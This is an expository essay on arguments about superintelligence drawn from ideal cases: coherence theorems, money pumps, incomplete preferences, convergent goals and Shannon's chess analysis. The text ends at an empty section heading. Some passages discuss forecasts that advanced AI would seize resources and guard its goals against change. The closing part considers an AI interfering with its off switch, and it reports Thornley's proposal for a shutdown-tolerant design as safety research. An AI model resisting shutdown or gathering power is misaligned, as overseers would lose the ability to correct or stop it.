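# Reasoning about superintelligence from ideal cases: coherence, selection, convergent goals and optimisation

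## Why people reason about superintelligence from ideal cases

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, so researchers can't predict how it would behave by experimenting on it. Instead, they often reason from an ideal agent or process that mathematics can describe exactly, such as an agent whose preferences never conflict or a computer with no limit on its speed. A limiting argument is an argument that a very advanced AI will have some property because an ideal case of this kind has it. Several well-known forecasts rest on such arguments, including the forecast that an advanced AI would gather resources and guard its goals against change.

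### Forecasting a win without forecasting the moves

Engineers normally test a system before they rely on it. In a 2015 account of its approach, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematics of AI safety, argued that testing is essential for a superintelligence but not enough. It gave the example of Bird and Layzell, who in 2002 used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds new designs from the better of its old ones, to produce an oscillator on a circuit board. One design didn't use the capacitors that a human engineer would have relied on. Instead, the tracks on the board worked as a radio receiver, and the circuit amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves, and MIRI expects the problem to be much larger when the search process is smarter than its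 designers.

People thinking ahead about superintelligence are also limited in what they can predict. When the novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, his editor, John Campbell, replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, generalises this: where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves.

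A reader of that entry objected that a person could find every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program by hand. This is true, but the reader grants that it would take too long to be feasible, and the person would be running Deep Blue rather than predicting its moves. The principle is best read as a claim about predicting moves with far less computation than the engine uses.

A spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still expect it to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. The spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, such as 5% each if there are twenty legal moves and the spectator has no idea which it will choose. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs,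 but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move increases the difference between these expectations. If RandomBlue plays it, it is probably a blunder. Deep Blue plays a move only when its calculations rate that move above every alternative, so the spectator has probably overlooked something good about it.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that the car will reach the airport without knowing which way it will turn at any junction. To make that prediction, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

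In chess, an observer knows the players' goal from the rules. We may not know a superintelligence's goal, in which case believing it is competent only lets us predict that it will probably get whatever it wants. Arbital suggests we can infer a little more. For example, someone who found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could work out that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. It is therefore useful to look for properties that capable agents share whatever their goals, and people look for these in ideal cases.

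### Agents, lotteries and dominated strategies

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in every situation it could face. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) defines a policy as a possibly random rule for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

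Actions seldom have certain results, so what an agent really chooses between are lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better, and the expected utility of a lottery L is the probability-weighted sum

EU(L) = Σ L(ω) · u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes, L(ω) is the probability of an outcome and u(ω) its utility. Suppose a delivery drone has two routes. The fast one gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.9 and loses it with probability 0.1. The slow one is on time with probability 0.7 and an hour late otherwise. With utilities of 10 for on time, 4 for late and 0 for lost, the fast route scores 9.0 and the slow one 8.2. If a lost parcel counts as −20 instead, the fast route falls to 7.0 and the slow one becomes the better choice.

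An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest expected utility. The definition concerns only choices, so the drone might meet it even if nothing inside it represents expected utilities as numbers.

A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If the drone could fly the fast route at the same speed and risk on half the charge, and its battery matters to it at all, flying on the full charge is dominated. An outsider can call this a mistake without knowing how bad a lost parcel is. Dominated strategies appeal to people who reason about superintelligence in large part because they seem to let an observer judge an agent's choices while knowing very little about its goals.

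### The four steps of a limiting argument

Every limiting argument has the same form. The short example below illustrates it, following Levine's sketch of why anyone would expect agents to maximise utility.

1. A theorem or model about an ideal case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four consistency conditions, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function.
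2. A pressure premise, which is a claim that something pushes real systems towards the ideal case. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer (a money pump), so competition gradually favours agents without such circles.
3. A transfer premise, which is a claim that what holds of the ideal case also holds, roughly, of systems near it. An AI with a few leftover inconsistencies will still act much as a perfectly consistent one would.
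4. A conclusion about advanced AI. A superintelligence will act more or less as an expected utility maximiser.

Levine hedges the second step, writing that competition "may" have this effect, and the sketch leaves out the transfer premise. This treatment of the premises is common. The theorem gets the attention because it is the part with a proof, but it implies nothing about any actual AI without the two premises. How much the theorem covers is also open to dispute. Elliott Thornley asked in 2023 whether arguments about dominated strategies imply utility maximisation at all, and *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* starts from his doubt.

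The pressure could also come from within the system rather than from competition. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI able to improve itself would be driven to clarify its goals, write them down as a utility function and bring its actions closer to rational economic behaviour. Training is a third possible source. Reinforcement learning, now the main method for training AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, which gives training an explicit objective, although Levine warns that the trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal.

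A transfer premise has to be argued for property by property, as chess shows. A perfect player knows whether any position is won, drawn or lost. Stockfish, a chess engine that beats any human, must in some sense be near perfect play, but it can mistake a drawn position for a won one. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position where White has extra pieces that cannot break through and Black can move his king back and forth for ever. A human sees at once that the game is a draw, while Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. Stockfish therefore shares the perfect player's ability to beat people, but not its sound judgement of every position.

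The conclusion describes where development ends, but not when or how it gets there. Lawfare's reviewer listed what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions left unsettled by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A sound argument from the limiting case could leave that question just as open.

### The ideal cases in use

Coherence arguments start with an ideal agent that never chooses a dominated strategy, or one whose preferences satisfy a list of consistency conditions. The conclusion is that this agent maximises expected utility. Omohundro brought this economic picture of the rational agent into the discussion of self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky and MIRI made it a standard part of their own discussion.

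In selection arguments, the ideal case is whatever survives strong selection. The selection may come from evolution, a market or the training of a neural network, and John Wentworth's programme *Selection Theorems* studies what kind of agent would survive each.

People who argue for convergent goals start from the whole range of things an agent might ultimately want and look for what would be useful for nearly all of them. Omohundro's examples included computing power and other resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit him, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others with warning that even an AI with harmless goals could do harm while pursuing such things. They found these arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to model them formally.

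Strong optimisation is the process of pushing a measured score as high as it will go, rather than a kind of agent. Levine gives the example of a content recommender. Its designers want to benefit its users but measure benefit by time spent on the platform, so material that leaves people angry or addicted can score well.

The remaining ideal case is an agent with unlimited computing power, which can work out every consequence of what it knows. The best-known specification of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. In *Unphysically large finite computer*, Yudkowsky sometimes prefers a machine that is finite but too large to fit in the universe, because it avoids mathematical pitfalls that come with infinite ones. He guesses that a clever civilisation might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of the universe.

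### Unbounded analysis and the chess-playing machine

Reasoning about what a program would do with unlimited computing power is called unbounded analysis, and a standard defence of it comes from the history of chess. In the 1830s the showman Johann Mälzel toured America with the Turk, an automaton that seemed to play chess. Edgar Allan Poe watched it in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 he correctly argued in an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger that a man was hidden inside. He also claimed to prove from first principles that no machine could play chess. In the passage that History of Information reprints, Poe compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating engine. He argues that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step necessarily follows from the one before, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and the opponent's free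 choice interrupts any sequence the machine has begun.

A century later, Shannon (1950) showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that Poe's argument fails because the next move does not have to be known in advance if a machine can consider every possible move. From the current position, the machine lists every legal move, then every reply to each, until every line of play has ended. Every line does end, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the branch with the highest value and Black the branch with the lowest, until it has a value for the current position and a best move for White. Each step follows necessarily from the one before, as in Babbage's engine. Poe lacked the idea of searching a tree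 of possibilities. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church did their work on what computation is in the years between his essay and Shannon's paper.

Nobody could run the program. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ lines of play for a forty-move game. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move (the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶). He therefore kept the tree and the backward reasoning but stopped the search after a few moves and scored the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns. Practical chess programs developed from this compromise. *Chess and Informatics*, a university overview of the subject, dates the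 first programs that could beat club players to the 1960s and the first computer win in a game against a master to 1978. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

Defenders of unbounded analysis conclude that knowing how to solve a problem in principle can leave decades of work to do. They add that someone who could not write the program even for an arbitrarily large computer is probably missing a concept, as Poe was, and is not ready to write a practical version. MIRI looked for missing concepts of this kind. Its test problem is to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, using a computer the size of Jupiter connected to robotic factories. The program would have to model the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and pick the plan whose predicted future contains the most diamond. A known brute-force method models the world by trying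 every program up to some size as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. But each hypothesis is a black box that outputs only predicted sensor readings, so there is nowhere in it to find carbon atoms and count them, however large the computer is.

The second lesson is convincing for programs that people write by hand. It is less clearly convincing for trained neural networks, because researchers have built very capable ones without being able to say in advance what program the training would find. MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that deep learning had come a long way through trial and error, with little theory behind it. It still argued for theory, but on grounds of safety, because people will want to be confident in a superintelligence before they switch it on, and trial and error can give them that confidence only afterwards.

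In the chess story, ideal cases supplied good concepts but less reliable predictions. Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost. A true machine, he wrote, "would always win", because the principle that let it play chess at all could be extended to let it win every game, and no inventor would have stopped before doing so. This is a limiting argument. It starts from an ideal chess machine, treats the inventor's ambition as the pressure towards that ideal, and draws a conclusion about real machines. Shannon called it a non sequitur. Poe was right that perfect play needs no new principle, since the same search would produce it, but by Shannon's arithmetic that search would have to cover 10¹²⁰ lines of play, which is infeasible however ambitious the inventor is.

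A correct description of perfect chess can still mislead people about how strong players play. Shannon imagined a game between two "mental giants" of the sort game theory assumes. They sit down, draw colours and look at the board for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. We can't learn from this how Deep Blue or Kasparov plays. *Belief and Incompleteness* describes two chess programs that make a similar mistake about themselves. Each knows the rules, and the rules determine whether White can force a win, so each concludes that it must already know the answer and has no reason to play.

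Proponents of unbounded analysis acknowledge that it can go wrong in several ways. Nobody can run the code, so errors that a computer would quickly expose may go unnoticed for years. The results may also not apply to realistic systems.

A subtler failure is to simplify away the part of the problem that was confusing. Suppose the question is how an AI could trust a successor it is about to build. One simplification is to assume unlimited computing power, so that the AI can simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. This works only for successors weaker than their makers, because a system that simulates another exactly has to be the larger of the two. It leaves out the interesting case, where an AI builds something at least as capable as itself. One warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to state exactly what the simplification removed and require the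 next attempt to include it. In this example, the next attempt would have to show how the first AI could approve the second without knowing its every action.

An undefined term can also hide the confusion. A theorist might write that an ideal chess program plays the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", give that quantity a Greek letter and prove things about it. A programmer following the paper could write the code that displays the board and reads in the opponent's moves, but not the function that computes goodness. The usual test for an unbounded solution is therefore whether someone could write it as a program that would run, given only a large enough computer. A model of an agent that can damage its own hardware fails this test if its formula for the value of an action includes a term for "all effects on the agent itself" but gives no way to calculate it.

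## What coherence theorems and money pumps prove

Writers on AI safety have cited about half a dozen theorems to support the claim that an advanced agent will maximise expected utility. The theorems are sound, but most describe agents that satisfy a list of conditions and imply nothing about what happens to an agent that violates one. To show that violating a condition leads to losses, people use money pumps, which rest on further assumptions about what the agent can foresee and which trades it is offered.

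### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, so X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where 0 < p < 1. The theorem assumes four axioms.

- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A traveller prefers Rome, prefers Oslo or likes them exactly equally.
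- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, likes coffee at least as much as water.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a one-in-ten chance of an apple to a one-in-ten chance of a banana.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse. Someone who prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, would swap a certain $1 for $2 with a small enough risk of death.

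Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility as Y. As Levine notes, u is unique except for its scale and zero point, which are also the only differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof builds the utility function from the agent's preferences. It gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The delivery drone from the previous section has utilities of 10 for on time, 4 for late and 0 for lost, so it is indifferent between a parcel that is certainly late and a gamble with a 40% chance of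 arriving on time and a 60% chance of being lost. Independence lets us replace "late" with this gamble wherever it occurs. The slow route, with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of being late, then becomes a gamble with a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82% chance of arriving on time. The fast route has a 90% chance, so the drone prefers it.

Nothing here concerns losses or exploitation. An agent that violates an axiom isn't an expected utility maximiser, and that is all that follows.

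### The other theorems

AI safety writers cite coherence theorems to support the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, compared the theorems with that claim.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows | Does it mention dominated strategies? |
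|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms on preferences between lotteries, with the probabilities given | The agent maximises expected utility | No |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences, with no probabilities given | The agent maximises expected utility, using probabilities that its preferences reveal | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms on preferences between propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts | Probabilities and desirabilities that fit the preferences | No |
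| Dutch book, for beliefs | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | It will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its beliefs violate the probability axioms | Yes, but it constrains only beliefs |
| Dutch book, for updating | The same, with bets before and after new evidence | It will accept such bets if and only if it updates by some rule other than conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule | Yes, but it constrains only beliefs |
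| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities | No |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | No other policy dominates the agent's policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Yes |

The Dutch book theorems are about guaranteed losses. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. It pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It has spent $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. The guaranteed loss is a good reason to avoid such beliefs, but it doesn't constrain what the agent wants.

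The complete class theorem comes closest to the claim. Suppose an umbrella is worth 8 to someone if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, taking nothing is worth 2 and 9, and a leaky raincoat is worth 4 and 4. The umbrella is better than the raincoat whether or not it rains, so no probability of rain makes the raincoat the best choice. The umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 40%, and taking nothing is best if it is below. The theorem generalises this pattern. But the example starts with numbers for how good each outcome is, and an agent can supply those only if it can compare all the outcomes with one another. The theorem therefore has to assume completeness and transitivity, two of the axioms in question.

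None of these theorems establishes the claim, which is what Thornley means by his title. Several commenters objected to the title, and one compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions might fail. Thornley is happy for people to use "coherence theorem" however they like, as long as they don't treat the theorems as proof of the stronger claim. He is right about the stronger claim, and the rest of the dispute is about what to call a "coherence theorem".

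Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, in which Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley objects that the derivation leaves out both completeness and continuity. Without completeness, ruling out circular preferences doesn't establish transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view on how A compares with C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences that anyone could exploit. For choices under uncertainty, Omohundro relied on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by Green, who had assumed every axiom except independence.

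### Two money pumps

The best-known pump exploits circular preferences. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a version that it credits to Omohundro. An agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city it prefers to the one it is in. Starting in Berkeley, it rides to San Francisco, to San Jose and back to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end up where it began, and is ready to go round again. An observer can see the waste without knowing which city is best, provided that the agent cares about money and not about the rides themselves. (A later section deals with the objection that any behaviour, including riding in circles, maximises some utility function.)

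The pump also works only if the agent doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that exactly three rides are on offer and works backwards from the last. In San Jose, it would take the third ride and finish in Berkeley, $150 poorer. In San Francisco, it would therefore be choosing between staying there, $50 poorer, and finishing in Berkeley, $150 poorer, so it would stay. At the start, then, the first ride leads to San Francisco for $50, which the agent is willing to pay, so it takes that ride and stops there. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in the standard story treats each choice as its last.

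An agent with circular preferences could also avoid the loss by refusing to pay for anything. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book with a pump for each of the four axioms, rules this out by requiring that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so they would pay some sum, perhaps tiny, to get X instead of Y.

Arbital's other pump exploits violations of independence, starting from the Allais paradox. Offered $1 million for certain (1A) or a 90% chance of $5 million (1B), most people take 1A. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million (2A) or a 9% chance of $5 million (2B), most take 2B. No utility function fits both choices, because 2A is a one-in-ten chance of getting 1A and 2B is a one-in-ten chance of getting 1B. If u($0) = 0, the first choice implies u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m). The second implies 0.1 · u($1m) < 0.09 · u($5m), and multiplying both sides by ten gives u($1m) <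 0.9 · u($5m), which contradicts the first.

To turn this into a loss, suppose a switch determines whether the agent gets 2A or 2B. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays one cent to move it to B. Somebody then rolls two ten-sided dice, one after the other, and there is no prize unless the first shows a 9. If it does, the agent will get $1 million for certain with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with it at B. It therefore pays another cent before the second roll to move the switch back, spending two cents in total to restore the original setting. If the first die shows anything else, the agent gets nothing wherever the switch is, and it has wasted one cent. In both cases, it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

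Looking ahead helps this agent too. If it knows about the second offer, it can predict that it will switch back after a 9, so it keeps its money because paying the first cent would gain it nothing. It still does worse than it would like, because it prefers 2B but can't get it, and it would pay a little to have the second offer withdrawn. Alternatively, it could pay the first cent and stick to its plan after a 9, which decision theorists call resolute choice. The agent loses two cents only if it fails to foresee the second offer and chooses after the first die as though the game had just begun.

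Philosophers have therefore looked for money pumps that work on agents with foresight. These usually rely on backward induction, which means working back from the last choice, and assume that an agent expects to choose rationally later even if it has just chosen irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, avoid that assumption for one class of agents. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers bets with known odds. For example, it might prefer to bet on an urn that is half red and half black rather than one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour it has to bet on. Elga and Gustafsson argue that, under general conditions, such agents will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free.

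### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness has attracted less attention than the other axioms, partly because agents seem to satisfy it automatically. An agent offered X or Y has to do something. If it reliably takes one, it prefers that one. If it sometimes takes X and sometimes Y, it seems to be indifferent.

Thornley replies that an agent can lack a strict preference in two ways, which can be distinguished by slightly improving one option. Someone choosing between two pots, each holding ten $1 bills, has no preference. If an eleventh bill is added to one pot, they take that one, so they were indifferent before. The same person may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case they have a preferential gap, meaning that neither egg ≽ album nor album ≽ egg holds. Completeness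 rules out such gaps. Someone can have a preferential gap between the egg and the album and still choose one arbitrarily.

Preferences with gaps can still have a lot of structure. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. The remaining axioms yield a set of expected utilities instead of just one, like a committee that prefers X to Y only if all its members do. Suppose one member scores the egg at 5 and the album at 3, while another scores them at 3 and 5. The committee prefers neither, and it still prefers neither if an extra dollar adds 0.1 to both members' scores for the egg.

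Such agents face puzzles about gambles. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same odds as the right, but each possible prize is a dollar better. Yet however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must still prefer the left box. Rationality may therefore constrain an agent's choices even when its preferences are incomplete.

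An AI might also have gaps for practical reasons. One commenter on Thornley's post suggested that comparing every pair of options may take too much computation, or that an AI may learn its values from people, who also have gaps. Another doubted that an advanced and reflective AI would leave important comparisons unsettled, and expected it to spend some effort working out whether the egg or the album was worth more.

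### Thornley's policy against the pump

The simplest pump against gaps comes from Ruth Chang. In it, A is the egg, B is the album, and A-minus is the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A-minus. It makes at most two choices, and knows both in advance. At the first, it can keep A, which ends the game, or trade it for B. If it trades, it can then keep B or trade it for A-minus. Since it has no preference against either trade, it may make both and end up with A-minus when it could have had A.

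Here, unlike in the taxi loop, the agent's preferences allow a bad trade but never require one. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. An agent that gives up A for B will then refuse A-minus, because it has turned down A, and will keep the album. Since it never preferred A-minus to the album, following the policy never goes against its preferences.

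Thornley has a short proof that, even in a more complicated game, the policy never forbids the option the agent likes best. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it uses backward induction on a game it knows in advance. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. This hurts the agent only if it prefers B to C. But then C is also worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent that looked ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse and kept A.

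A commenter found a case that the policy handles badly. An agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble turns out badly. Someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of X, which is still better than what it has. Under the policy, the agent must refuse this offer because it once turned down X. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning down X. The agent may still end up with less than X, but only through bad luck.

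Gustafsson has a stronger pump, meant to compel the agent rather than tempt it. In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. At the second choice, A is out of reach and the agent has no preference between B and A-minus, so trading B for A-minus can't be irrational. But making both trades is irrational, and an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first trade must be irrational. Gustafsson concludes that an agent must always keep A when the alternative is a choice between B and A-minus, and he uses this requirement to build a pump that forces agents with gaps into a loss.

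Thornley's policy violates separability, because it makes the second choice depend on what the agent turned down earlier. He argues that this doesn't matter for prediction. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas a forecast about AI needs the premise that advanced agents will in fact ignore options they have turned down. An agent that avoids losses by remembering those options has an obvious reason not to ignore them. This argument seems right, although it leaves open whether Gustafsson's principle is correct as a standard of rationality. A commenter also questioned the requirement to keep A, arguing that an agent that can safely refuse A-minus when the time comes has no need to avoid the situation.

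If the policy works, it also affects the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences are complete in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity.

### What the policy costs

The policy's main weakness is that it relies on the agent knowing the trades in advance. A commenter described a money pump against an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. If the agent is offered A or C, it will sometimes take C. It will then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it ends up with A but two pence poorer. Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw these offers would treat C as a route to "A minus two pence" and choose A at once. But he added that he had become less convinced that foreknowledge is a reasonable assumption when predicting what advanced AI will do. He conceded that this pump seems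 to work without foreknowledge, and that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

The same agent behaves oddly even with foresight. If choosing A at the start costs a penny, the agent will pay, because the alternative costs it two. Without the later offers, it will sometimes choose C. The agent is therefore paying to avoid extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it could have had.

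Another commenter noted that the agent needs memory to keep track of every option it has turned down, and might do better by using that memory for something else. Others argued that agents with complete preferences are simpler, so a search for powerful agents would tend to find something close to an expected utility maximiser even if no theorem requires it. This may well be true, but none of these theorems addresses what a search would tend to find.

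Several critics thought Thornley was attacking a position nobody holds. They argued that a powerful AI could violate the axioms over one trivial matter that never comes up, and the forecasts about superintelligence would hardly change. Thornley replied that his argument doesn't depend on violations being rare. Given his assumptions, his agents can have any number of gaps in their preferences and still avoid dominated strategies in every situation. How much their behaviour differs from an expected utility maximiser's depends on the number and width of those gaps.

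### Why a committee might sign a contract

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues for completeness on the grounds that an agent with incomplete preferences would gain by completing them itself, rather than on the grounds that a trader could exploit it. Wentworth had previously argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, and he credits someone called Nate with changing his mind.

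In their example, John and David share a pizza. From time to time, somebody offers to swap it for one with a randomly chosen topping, and either can veto the swap. They score the toppings as follows.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They would do better with a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the contract moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 on average.

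Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case in which an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. By adding the missing preferences at random, with suitable probabilities, the agent can make itself more likely to end up with B and less likely to end up with A, without giving anything up. They conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable, and that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising utility.

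They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. The two also need to agree about which offers are likely to come. In a comment on the post, Thornley raised the most important objection here, that the argument covers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. That rule does cause losses. An agent that uses it and holds the egg will refuse to trade it for the album, even if it could then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. The contract prevents these losses, but a better rule might also prevent them without completing the agent's preferences.

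### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supplies such a rule and proves that it works. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and invulnerable if it is both. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers whole plans instead of single trades. It may follow any plan that is acceptable now, unless another plan that is acceptable now strictly dominated it at an earlier point. Thornley's policy, as he words it, depends only on options the agent has already turned down, so it wouldn't require the holder of the egg to trade for the album on the way to the egg plus a dollar. Petersen's rule would, because keeping the egg is a worse plan than making both trades.

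The theorems assume only that the agent's weak preferences never form a circle that contains a strict preference, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity. Petersen proves that an agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each step is invulnerable when it knows the whole decision tree, and also under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses a form of backward induction that explores each way of breaking a tie is invulnerable even without that restriction. The choice of rule matters, because Petersen also shows that the same backward induction can leave the agent worse off than it need be when used with Strong Maximality, a rule that Bradley proposed in 2015 and that Petersen's rule refines.

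This answers Wentworth and Lorell's general claim, since an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising a single utility function. It doesn't resolve a commenter's worry about Thornley's policy, that an agent that always acts consistently with its past choices may look from the outside as though it had complete preferences. Thornley agreed in part. Once the agent has chosen the egg over the album, it must act as if it prefers the egg to a slightly worse album, although it may still have no preference between the egg and a slightly better album. After a wide enough variety of choices, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though it could take a very long time to reach that point or never reach it.

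Petersen calls this process trammelling and argues that it is limited. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have picked either when it chose its plan. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, he proves that no gaps close if no new options appear, and that if new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options sets a permanent limit on how many gaps can close. A commenter on Petersen's post argued that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first step, when the agent picks its plan. Both descriptions fit the mule, and which one matters depends on whether one wants an agent whose plan is open at the start or one that stays undecided as it acts.

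### Gaps as a safety feature

Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to design an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. The AI would have a preferential gap between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. If it were indifferent between them, any small advantage would be enough reason to interfere with the off switch. With a gap, a small advantage need not be enough, just as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post partly in response, and concluded that anyone who wants to use gaps for safety has to find a way around their argument. Petersen meant his theorems as a check on the design, which needs an agent that is capable enough to avoid foreseeable losses and that stays willing to shut down as time passes. The theorems show that an agent with gaps can avoid foreseeable losses, and they give some support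 for the claim that it would stay willing to shut down. The commenter who doubted Petersen's account of trammelling didn't see how to solve the shutdown problem even with a way to keep the gaps stable.

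## Whether avoiding dominated strategies makes an AI goal-directed

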